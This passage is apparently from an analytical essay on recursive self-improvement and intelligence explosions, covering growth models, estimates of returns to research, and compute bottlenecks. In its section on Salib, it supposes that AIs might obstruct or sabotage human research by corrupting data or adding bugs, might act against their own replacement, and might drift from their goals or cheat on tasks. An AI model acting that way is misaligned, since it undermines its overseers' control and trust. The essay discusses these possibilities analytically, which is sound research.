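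Good's conclusion also passes the test. In the 1962 essay, he explained that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". If someone built an ultraintelligent machine and science continued at its usual pace, he would have been wrong. Because an observation could refute his claim, it doesn't follow from definitions alone, so Good was not entitled to say that the explosion would happen "unquestionably".

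Yudkowsky asks both sides of the debate to test themselves this way, by writing down how they expect returns to change as an AI reinvests its gains and then stating which historical facts would rule out their view. One argument for large returns is that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky calls this "incredibly oversimplified", but a much longer interval would have counted against it. One argument for small returns is that most problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance. Steady gains from steady increases in computing power would count against that.

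A claim with exceptions can appear to pass the test without really passing it. Chalmers's phrase "absent defeaters" would excuse any failure if a defeater were anything that prevents an explosion, but he rejects that definition because it would make his conclusion nearly trivial. However, he admits that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the system never had the capacity. If an AI company automated its research and then slowed down because it lacked chips, a supporter of the argument could call the shortage a defeater, and a critic could call the slowdown a refutation. They would need to agree beforehand on how to count such a shortage.

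### What the argument was for

A claim that fails the test can still be useful in a debate if an opponent has overlooked what their own words imply. Someone who accepts that machines will surpass people at every intellectual activity but insists that people will always design the best machines contradicts themselves, as Good's definition makes obvious. Soares and Bensinger offer a similar historical defence in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, a 2022 post responding to people who asked why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, had spent so much time on a point that seemed obvious.

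Soares and Bensinger answer that the argument was not obvious to the people MIRI was arguing with. When Soares joined the field in 2013 or 2014, he often heard that human-level AI was impossible or would never exceed people by much. As Soares reads him, the economist Robin Hanson held that human power comes from accumulated culture, so a superintelligence could not outstrip the rest of humanity. Soares and Bensinger say the important conclusion was always that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly leave humans far behind, not that people should expect a seed AI. They add that if the argument seems obvious now, that may be because earlier writers made it successfully.

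This defends Chalmers's argument better than Good's. Good starts with a machine that already far exceeds humans, and a person who denies that AI could do so has no reason to accept that premise. Chalmers starts with a system only slightly above the human level, so his argument could change that person's mind, but it needs the proportionality thesis to do so. The conclusion that Soares and Bensinger defend also includes the word "rapidly", and none of the definitions imply anything about speed.

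They also believe events have vindicated the argument, citing AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level by playing against itself. AlphaZero is good evidence that machines can surpass centuries of human expertise in a narrow field. But people designed it, and it did not design a better successor, so it supports the argument's conclusion but not the reasoning used to reach it.

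One person who replied to the post called its history somewhat inaccurate, citing the Singularity Institute's website from around 2006 as evidence that the institute, MIRI's predecessor, intended to build a seed AI. The commenter also recalled that Yudkowsky, in a 2011 debate with Hanson, jokingly called the organisation the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion.

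Soares and Bensinger accept that a seed AI was Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning succeeded, but doubt that this explains most of the discussion. Both accounts may be partly right, since an organisation can plan for an event and also use it to win an argument. The plan matters because it depended on much more than an obvious truth. Anyone planning to build a seed AI needs to believe that a small program could find large improvements to itself, and keep finding them.

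Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in the same discussion by asking why AI should be so much better at improving AI than at other work. Improving AI is one of many things that people do, so he expected machines to surpass us at it at around the same time as at other tasks. He suggested, as a deliberately made-up range, that AI would be superhuman at 15% to 60% of tasks before it was superhuman at AI research. In that case, it would already be transforming other parts of the economy, and its own development would speed up over years as it took over more of the research. He also doubted that k above 1 marks a critical threshold, because even very weak systems can meet that condition. He thought the threshold mattered less than how long each improvement takes.

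Good's definition doesn't settle Christiano's question, because it describes a machine that surpasses people at everything and doesn't specify the order in which it gained its abilities. The evidence from Anthropic is mixed. Claude quickly took over most of the company's coding, which suggests that AI may become able to do parts of AI research early, but it was much less reliable when a researcher's own next step was already strong. Soares replied to Christiano that his own expectation of sudden change did not depend on recursive self-improvement. He guessed that he and Yudkowsky had sometimes confused the point at which an AI can improve itself with other critical thresholds, including whatever separates humans from chimpanzees.

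## The false readings: that self-improvement must happen and must run away

Some claims about recursive self-improvement predict what AI systems will do and how fast, so they are neither trivial nor true by definition. Three of them often appear together: that an AI must rewrite its own mind to improve itself, that an AI able to improve itself will do so, and that progress will run away once AI does all the research. The first is false of the systems companies build today. The other two may be true, but nobody has shown that they must be.

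### Whether an AI has to rewrite its own mind

In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined a program that edits the algorithm it thinks with, which he called "rewriting your own source code in RAM". Simon Lermen quotes the phrase in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* and compares the idea to a merger of the human mind with evolution, in which the thing that thinks also does the designing. Such an AI would enlarge its short-term memory if it noticed that it was too small for research.

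A present-day model has no line of code that sets how well it remembers or reasons. Those abilities come from billions of weights, and neither the model nor its makers can tell what most of them do. A model may therefore recognise that its memory is inadequate without knowing how to improve it. An AI can still improve AI without understanding how it or its successor works. Lermen expects automated AI research to consist mostly of what human researchers already do, which is to select training data, tune settings and build better practice tasks, and then see whether test scores rise. A-Evolve-Training, the system that managed another model's post-training for weeks, changed the data and the training recipe in this way.

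The LessWrong discussion *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* calls building a successor "easy" RSI and self-modification "hard" RSI. GPT-5 training GPT-6 from scratch would be easy RSI. In hard RSI, GPT-5 would turn itself into a different kind of network without losing any of the information in its weights.

The boundary is not always this clear. One person in the discussion proposed a "medium" case, in which an AI adds parameters that do nothing at first but become useful with further training. The result has the old weights and a new structure, so we could call it either the same system or a new one.

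Lermen thinks that a self-rewriting AI would very likely cause a fast takeoff, a rapid rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially too, but with slower feedback. Slower feedback is a reasonable expectation when every improvement has to go through a training run. But an AI that can read its own code doesn't automatically know which changes would make it better. Programmers can read every line of a compiler, but its self-improvement loop still stops until someone thinks of a new optimisation.

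### Which route preserves an AI's goals

According to the LessWrong post, hard RSI carries no danger of misalignment, here meaning that the improved system has different goals from the original. That is true only because the post defines hard RSI as a change that keeps all goals intact. A real attempt at self-modification could alter them. Salib, a law professor who has written about AI's incentives to improve itself, pointed out in a forum reply that a system with altered goals would not want to change back. A backup would then help only if something other than the altered system decided when to restore it.

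What an AI changes may matter more than whether it remains the same system. *Research agenda: Supervising AIs improving AIs* tentatively judges that improving an AI through its training data is riskier than improving its architecture. Current models get most of their behaviour from their data, and most advances in training algorithms so far seem value-neutral. The agenda compares this to people, whose values change mainly through culture rather than brain evolution. If this is right, an AI might preserve its goals better by training a new architecture on the old data than by training its existing network on new data.

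Transparency would also help, because an AI of the kind Yudkowsky imagined could find out how it encodes its preferences and copy them on purpose. Lermen notes that opaque systems would face the same alignment problem with their successors that people face with AI, and that each generation could drift further from the original goals. A more capable successor might learn to cheat on practice tasks that a weaker predecessor designed. But an AI that preserves its goals perfectly is safer for people only if those goals were acceptable to begin with. Lermen expects both routes to end in a loss of human control by default.

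### Whether an AI that can improve itself will do so

The usual argument that an AI will improve itself is that greater ability helps with almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a well-known version of it in 2008. On this argument, nobody has to program a desire for improvement. An AI that cares only about making paper clips still has a reason to become a better engineer, because a better engineer can make more paper clips.

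Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the same reasoning gives most AIs a strong reason not to improve themselves. A more capable system with different goals threatens its creator, whether that creator is a person or another AI. Salib writes of AIs that "fear" improvement, meaning only that a goal-seeking system would act as if it did.

He tests several ways the paper-clip AI might try to make a safe successor. If it tells the successor to collect steel, the successor may dismantle its creator's hardware for the metal. If it gives the successor a copy of its own objective, and that objective counts only the clips the system itself makes, the two will compete for resources. It could instead connect both systems to the same measure of success, so that neither can score without the other.

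Salib thinks this would fail too, because AI systems often learn goals that differ from what their training rewards. He cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests that each required a key. Chests always outnumbered keys in training, so it was worth collecting every key. When the researchers put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It had apparently learned to value keys for their own sake.

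The paper-clip AI might similarly have learned to value bending metal. If its successor finds that casting is more efficient and learns to value casting, paper-clip production will rise, but the original will have lost what it cared about. To prevent this, the original AI would have to identify its own learned goals among billions of weights and transfer them to the successor. People have the same difficulty when they try to identify an AI's goals.

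Whether an AI would act on this danger depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving AI, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib expects recognition of the risk to come first and alignment last. Most people can understand the risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and none has solved alignment. GPT-4 could explain the arguments for AI risk but was not yet good at machine-learning research. If Salib is right about the order, an AI that reached roughly human ability would see the danger and stop improving itself until it had solved alignment. If alignment proved easier than improving AI, the AI would not need to stop, but Salib argues that people would then probably solve alignment soon too.

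Even if each AI preferred to hold back, competition might force them all to continue. Salib thinks AIs could avoid this more easily than people can, since there would be few of them at first and they might be able to inspect each other's code. They might also sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs. On the Lawfare podcast he was more modest, saying that the danger from recursive self-improvement is "somewhat lower" than the standard account suggests if AIs learn to recognise the risk first.

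### Objections to Salib

Salib's argument is weakest for small or reversible improvements. Faster processors, better search tools and programs for particular jobs could make an AI more capable without much effect on its goals. It could also run temporary copies of itself and delete them after each task. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively low-risk, but replies that getting it might require conspicuous action in the physical world, and that thinking much faster could itself change an AI's priorities. Still, an AI might improve a lot through cautious steps, and it might become better at checking the riskier ones.

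Staying the same can also be dangerous for an AI. Companies regularly replace their models, and a replacement built by people won't necessarily share the old model's goals. Suppose an AI estimates a 10% chance of achieving its goals if it waits and a 30% chance if it builds a successor that it can't fully align. It does better to build the successor, although it will probably fail either way. Salib treats the threat of replacement as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research. But an AI that doubts it can obstruct everyone has a reason to improve itself quickly.

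The claim that copies would compete depends on the system having goals that refer to itself. Salib thinks such goals are likely, because training usually rewards a system for what it does, not what others do. He accepts that two systems would have the same goal if each got credit for every paper clip in the universe. An AI with such a goal could cooperate with its copies.

The argument also assumes that an AI can't read its own goals. This is reasonable for today's networks, but not for the transparent AI in Yudkowsky's picture, for which self-improvement would be much less risky. Joshua Gans had earlier reached a conclusion similar to Salib's using formal economic models. According to Salib, those models needed the stronger assumptions that an AI could not solve alignment and that it could improve only by creating narrower systems specialised in gaining power.

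An AI's preferences may not matter much if people decide whether it works on its successors. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI already have AI systems do this work, whether or not the systems have any goal that it would serve. Salib limits his argument to systems that pursue their own goals, and he separately calls it a serious danger that people might use narrow, unaware systems to improve AI. A reluctant AI would slow progress only if it could refuse or sabotage the work, and rivals would catch up unless their systems did the same. Salib has shown that an AI could be able to improve itself and have good reason not to, but not that such an AI would usually hold back or that its reluctance would stop anyone else.

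### When fully automated research accelerates

Suppose that AI takes over all AI research. Many writers assume that progress must then run away, but a standard economic model shows that it could also slow down. The model starts with human researchers and goes back to a 1995 paper on economic growth by Charles Jones. If A is algorithmic efficiency and L is the number of researchers, then efficiency improves at the rate

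dA/dt = k L^a A^(1−b)

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent a gives the returns to parallel effort. If a is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises.

Now let AI systems replace the researchers. With a fixed amount of compute C, the number of AI researchers that a company can run is proportional to C × A, since doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many. Putting C × A in place of L gives

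dA/dt = k C^a A^(1+a−b)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k C^a A^(a−b). Because C is fixed, only the last factor can change. If a is greater than b, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If a is smaller than b, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises, even though AI does all the work.

The condition for acceleration is r > 1, where r = a/b is the *returns to research*. In steady growth, each doubling of total research effort brings r doublings of efficiency. Ord derives the same equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, but he uses r for the whole exponent, 1+a−b. Both versions of r exceed 1 in the same cases, but their values usually differ, so comparing estimates requires knowing which version each one uses.

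For example, suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.4, and the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes 12 months. The doubling provides twice as many AI researchers, which makes research about 1.52 times as fast, but harder ideas slow it by a factor of about 1.32. The growth rate therefore rises by about 15%, and the next doubling takes 10.4 months.

| b | r = a/b | Ord's r = 1+a−b | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
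|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 70 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 13.8 months | 42 months | 242 months |

Ten doublings make the algorithms 1,024 times as efficient. That takes less than six years if b is 0.4 and about twenty years if b is 0.8. Research is fully automated in both cases, so automation alone can't determine how long the doublings take.

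The initial speed-up from automation is separate from whether progress then accelerates or slows, and Davidson and Houlden's model in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* has a parameter for each. If the first doubling in the example took 1.2 months instead of 12, ten doublings would take only 24 months with b at 0.8. Progress would be slowing the whole time, but a rival two years behind would still face algorithms a thousand times as efficient as its own. Ord makes a similar point about danger in general. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed never increased again, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

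The equation also leaves out improvements in the quality of AI researchers, because it assumes that better algorithms only provide more of them. Ord therefore treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence when that was more productive. If each generation of AI researchers were also better at research than the last, progress could accelerate even with r somewhat below 1.

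### Published estimates of r

Measuring a and b separately is difficult, but researchers can estimate r from two growth rates. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency triples every year while effort doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. If effort also triples, r is 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, finds that r is probably above 1. It compares software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers, and finds that software has probably improved faster. In its model, AI that could fully automate AI research might produce far more advanced systems within months, even with fixed compute.

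Measuring research effort by the number of researchers probably overestimates r. Researchers also use compute for experiments, and if compute grew faster than the number of researchers, total effort did too. In the example above, correcting for this could by itself reduce r from 1.6 to 1.

Davidson and Houlden's later paper doesn't provide independent confirmation, because by their own account both their work and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. They also say that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influenced their results. A related 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho supports a weaker conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite it, together with Eth and Davidson's report, as evidence that past software progress would not have accelerated without some further feedback. In the equation, this means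 that b is above zero, but we still need to know whether a is larger than b.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025) uses growth rates from AI laboratories. According to an automatic summary by the Effective Altruism Forum, it puts annual growth at about 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for labour. It gives compute about two-thirds of the weight in research effort, so effort grows at about 1.15 and r comes to about 0.96. But if compute stays fixed, doubling AI labour much less than doubles total effort. Adjusting for this cuts the effective returns to about a third of that, roughly 0.3, which is well below the threshold. This assumption changes a borderline result into a clear slowdown, though whether compute for experiments limits research that strictly is a separate dispute.

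### The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues

Cunningham and colleagues also cover the period before full automation, when better AI adds to research effort but doesn't supply all of it. Their condition for acceleration multiplies three quantities:

r × (the rise in research effort per unit of capability) × (the rise in capability from better algorithms) > 1

They take r to be 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, based on how scores on the index relate to training compute. This is equivalent to about 6.5 points per unit on the natural-logarithm scale that the formula uses. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives their threshold of about 15% more research effort per index point.

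Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. The economists estimate the actual effect at 9%. They took the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been improving, and the published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect differ greatly. If we leave their other assumptions unchanged, those estimates imply the following:

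| What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Implied r | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| Initial training of frontier-scale models | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| Initial training, the estimate they use | 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| The whole development process, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| The whole development process, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

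The table shows that little can be concluded from the difference between 9% and 15%. With the highest estimate, the required gain falls below 9%, so the same evidence would suggest that self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. That is not a good reason to believe it has, because the fourfold gain is probably too high, and research effort may recently have more than tripled each year, which would lower r.

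Better data might still not settle what happens later. The method assumes steady growth, which an acceleration would end. Ord adds that without strong assumptions about the form of the growth equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. A value above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but a and b may change as research moves on to new problems.

Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways an acceleration could turn out to be a temporary "growth spurt". AI may improve only some parts of training, so that the other parts account for more and more of the cost. The parts it improves may also reach a limit. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient, however good its programmer is.

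The acceleration could also be confined to a few abilities, as Chalmers acknowledged of his own argument. The economists distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from "broad" capabilities, which produce value in the wider economy. Their condition for faster algorithmic progress includes only the narrow ones, so a company could gain a large lead in algorithms without the same lead in diplomacy, military planning or persuasion.

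### Whether diminishing returns rule out acceleration

The claim that diminishing returns prevent acceleration is equally unproven. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert presents a version of it in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects. He agrees that models are becoming central to their own development and expects major changes within a few years. But he thinks friction will increase as companies add more agents and compute, and that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect.

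One source of friction is that AI agents are best at improving a single measurable result, such as a model's error on a test set. Lambert says that leading researchers have to make many ideas work together, and that a model with better test scores isn't always more useful. In his experience, more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He also says that AutoML, software that searched automatically for better architectures and settings, caused excitement during his doctorate from 2017 to 2022 but never changed his job.

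AutoML is a useful warning against extrapolating from narrow successes, but it could not write a research plan or debug an unfamiliar program, and current agents can at least attempt both. Lambert himself expects AI to take over basic model research and some decisions about architecture. It is doubtful whether AI will discover entirely new approaches, and Lambert offers his judgement on that but no measurement.

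He also expects little benefit from running ever more agents in parallel. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could usefully manage 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Similar agents will also tend to propose similar solutions. One reader asked whether these limits are permanent or temporary. The limit on human managers would disappear if AI also managed the agents, though Lambert expects the AI managers to meet the same problem soon enough.

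The growth equation already includes diminishing returns to parallel work, which is why a is 0.6 in the example and not 1. Progress still accelerates there when b is 0.4, because efficiency gains keep adding researchers faster than the problems get harder. To rule out acceleration, Lambert would have to show that a is smaller than b, and his examples don't provide an estimate of either.

The same problem affects an older argument he quotes from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. Allen described a "complexity brake", in which progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder. The evidence in the passage is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and then declined. This supports a value of b above zero, if patents are a fair measure of new ideas. But the number of human inventors did not double whenever technology became twice as efficient, whereas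 the number of AI researchers might.

Lambert's remaining source of friction is political. People at AI companies decide who gets compute, and he doubts they would let an AI use billions of dollars' worth without supervision. He doesn't consider this a large obstacle to progress, but it makes a fully closed loop less likely. Cunningham and colleagues also mention opposition outside the companies. They report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local resistance. Such decisions could prevent an acceleration that is technically possible, but a company or government that expected a decisive advantage might decide differently.

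Forecasters have generally treated acceleration as possible but unlikely. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute (the amount of compute combined with algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%. Both groups answered before most of the recent gains from coding agents, so their answers are a weak guide to what they would say now.

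Lambert's forecast of linear progress, like Chalmers's proportionality thesis, is hard to test until someone chooses a scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear in ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. If Lambert means that algorithmic efficiency itself will grow linearly, then the exponent 1+a−b in the equation for fully automated research must be zero. With a at 0.6, b would have to be 1.6 and r about 0.38. That is close to the lowest value in the table above, and if compute keeps growing, r would have to be lower still.

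## More hardware compared with better algorithms and architecture

The condition r > 1 applies to a company that improves its software on a fixed stock of chips. In practice, AI companies buy more chips every year, and AI systems may eventually help design and build them. More hardware and better software can raise a model's test scores by the same amount, but they differ in how much the next improvement costs, how easily a rival can copy it and whether outsiders can see it.

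### The same labour from chips or from algorithms

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give a formula for the research labour of a company whose AI can fully replace a human researcher:

labour = human researchers + (algorithmic efficiency × inference compute) / compute per copy

Inference compute is the compute used to run trained models. Suppose the company has 1,000 human researchers and can run 10,000 copies of its AI. If it doubles its inference compute by buying more chips, it can run 20,000 copies. If its algorithms become twice as efficient instead, each copy needs half as much compute, so its existing chips can run 20,000 copies. Either way, the company has the equivalent of 21,000 researchers.

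To double the number of copies again with hardware, the company needs twice as many new chips as it bought the first time, plus the money, electricity and factory time to match. The extra AI researchers can't produce any of these just by thinking, but they can look for a better algorithm. Once they find one, the company can install it on every chip at almost no cost. The discovery is also worth more to a company with more chips. An algorithm that halves the compute needed to run a copy would add 10,000 copies at this company and a million at one with a hundred times the compute.

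Researchers can make each discovery only once, and the next one is usually harder. This is a disadvantage of relying on better algorithms and architecture rather than more hardware, since the millionth chip works as well as the first.

The formula also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of efficiency. Running a model more efficiently lets the company run more copies of the same AI, while training more efficiently gives it a better AI for the same money. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues model these separately and find that they can reinforce each other. Better models can look for more efficient ways to run AI, and the extra copies this allows can look for better ways to train it. This feedback between the two could produce self-sustaining acceleration even if improvements in training were too weak to do so alone.

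### What more compute buys

A company can use extra compute to run more copies, make each copy think faster, train a larger model or do more experiments. More copies help when the work divides easily, though they duplicate some of each other's work. Faster thinking helps with steps that must happen in order, but it is harder to get from extra compute than more copies are, because some computations have to wait for others and chips take time to exchange data. Faster copies may also have to wait for experiments. If testing an idea takes a week-long training run, a copy that thinks 30 times as fast as a person still gets one result a week.

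Larger training runs make the model more capable. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the compute used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. But most research compute goes into experiments rather than final training runs. One of their sources estimates that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 and only 10% for final training runs. A company that automates its research therefore has to divide its chips between running AI researchers and running experiments.

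### What better algorithms and architectures buy

Most simply, a better algorithm gets the same result with less compute. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses an estimate based on the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download. By this estimate, the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions has fallen by a factor of about 3.2 a year, not counting better hardware.

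Other improvements provide abilities that no affordable amount of compute would have provided. The usual growth equation can't represent these, because it treats many weak researchers as equivalent to one strong one. Tadepalli points out that it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He considers that implausible, and replaces the single quantity with two. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on tasks AI can do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

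In his model, neither can replace the other. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited copies make research at most 5.9 times as productive as it would be with people alone, at his preferred value for how easily one task substitutes for another. At 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. But if AI can do every task and the company can run only as many copies as it has human researchers, research capacity at most doubles, because greater capability spreads the same compute over more tasks without adding AI workers.

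A self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs both capability and efficiency to improve quickly enough. Tadepalli expresses each as a return to research, which must exceed 1, and estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When he varies the inputs within the range of published estimates, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of cases. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

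I think 1.07 is probably too high because, like some of the earlier estimates of r, it counts only staff as research effort. If total research effort tripled each year, the same efficiency estimate would give about 0.84. The capability figure is also uncertain, because Tadepalli infers the mix of long and short research tasks from 96 tasks in METR's test suite, which may not resemble a laboratory's workload.

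Like better algorithms, more hardware can give AI new abilities as well as increase the amount of work it does. One of Tadepalli's inputs is an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, and growth in compute accounts for the rest.

### Turchin's levels and the dispute over hardware

Turchin divides AI self-improvement into six levels: hardware, learning, code, goals, the number of AI copies, and outside resources such as money. These have about 30 sublevels. He argues that returns diminish at each level but gains multiply across levels. If each sublevel doubled performance, the total gain would be 2³⁰, or more than a billionfold, even without recursion.

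The arithmetic depends on the gains being independent. Turchin's evidence comes from chess programs, where the benefits of more processors and faster processors multiplied. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that a set of improvements to language models together made training only 7.9 times as efficient, although the individual gains multiplied to 21.7. Gains from hardware and software may still multiply, but 30 independent doublings seem unlikely.

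Turchin also claims that recursion happens in ideas and not in hardware. In his simplified example, an AI doubles the speed of its hardware and then buys twice as much of it. Its productivity rises fourfold, but the first improvement does not cause the second. He does count the idea that hardware is worth improving as recursive, because it leads to further ideas.

One reader replied that an improvement is recursive if it makes the AI better at improving itself, even if the next improvement is a different kind. On this view, faster hardware is part of the process if it helps an AI find a better algorithm. Turchin answered that this is hard to prove in any particular case.

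In the growth equation for fully automated research, more compute makes progress faster at any given level of efficiency, so the reader is right that hardware speeds up later improvements. But buying chips once doesn't change a or b, which determine whether progress accelerates. If the supply of chips doesn't depend on AI, hardware speeds up the loop without being part of it, and Turchin is right that the recursion is elsewhere.

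Hardware becomes part of the loop when better AI leads to more or better chips. The easiest way for this to happen is for a company to earn more as its models improve, then spend the money on chips to improve the models further. Cunningham and colleagues think it self-evident that this already happens at individual companies, although investors still pay for much of the spending. AI can also help design chips, as AlphaEvolve did when it simplified circuits for Google, and robots might one day build them.

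### The three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes how AI could take over more and more of this process. The table lists the room for growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Room for growth |
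|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new model | 50% | About 12 or 13 |
| Chip technology | Research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% | About 6 |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work | Years to build new factories | 80% | About 5, using energy captured on Earth |

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual, AI companies have all the data about it, and they can test results quickly. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and knowledge that specialists pass on in person. Chip production also needs advanced robotics. Even if AI automated software and chip research on the same day, software could go through several rounds of improvement before the first new chips arrived.

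Acceleration is most likely in the slowest loop. Twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots and factories, as long as raw materials last, and any improvement in robot design raises the returns further. For chip technology, each doubling of research inputs has historically led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. That ratio would be lower if the thinking increased without more laboratories and equipment. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% once chip technology joins the software loop, and at about 90% once chip production joins as well. These figures leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

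The estimates of room for growth are much rougher, and they describe how far physics might allow progress to go rather than forecast what engineers will achieve. For software, Forethought assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will need 10²⁹ arithmetic operations to train, compared with about 10²⁴ for a human lifetime of learning. AI could therefore improve by five orders of magnitude before it learns as efficiently as a person. The other seven orders of magnitude, which would require learning more efficiently than the brain, are little more than a guess. For chip technology, only about two of the six orders of magnitude are available with current methods, and the rest would require chips close to the physical minimum of energy per calculation. Chip production could add another nine if people or machines captured all the sun's energy.

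An explosion could therefore still come after a software loop slows down. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and stalls, then growth resumes slowly as AI transforms the chip industry. In another, software never accelerates by itself, and AI progress continues at about its 2020–2024 pace while industry expands, then speeds up until effective compute doubles within months.

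Each loop would also favour different companies and countries. A rapid software explosion would favour whoever already had the most AI chips and the best algorithms, and could concentrate power in a single company. Forethought expects those chips and algorithms to be in the United States. If progress also needed better chips, countries in the supply chain, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, would have influence over it. If progress needed vast numbers of new factories and power plants, China and the Gulf states would become more important because they can expand industry quickly.

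This part of the analysis depends on where chips and factories are now, so a long explosion would give other countries time to change the outcome. It also assumes that owners can keep their algorithms secret from rivals, which is harder than guarding a factory.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The software loop can run quickly on its own only if extra AI researchers are useful without extra compute for experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which describes how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and compute matter equally at first, and the number of researchers then increases a hundredfold while compute for experiments stays the same. The increase in total research effort depends on σ:

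| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | None |

If σ is above 1, effort can grow without limit as researchers multiply, and the returns to research determine whether progress accelerates. If σ is below 1, effort approaches a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu show that acceleration would then require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve (b below zero). They find this implausible because a fixed number of human researchers would then also have produced an explosion.

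The choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 give an estimated σ of 2.58. When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, the companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee, which suggests that labour and compute can easily replace each other.

The result reverses if experiments must grow with the size of the best models. A fixed amount of compute then allows fewer useful experiments as those models grow. The estimate of σ is −0.10 when the number of near-frontier experiments replaces raw compute. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this version, adding AI researchers without more experiments would achieve nothing.

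Neither estimate is reliable. The data cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used one-third as much compute for research as for training. The results could change if that ratio varied, though not if it were a different constant. The assumption especially weakens the second estimate because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. When a check of the first estimate used a different measure of compute prices, σ fell to 0.89, below the threshold, though not clearly so. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

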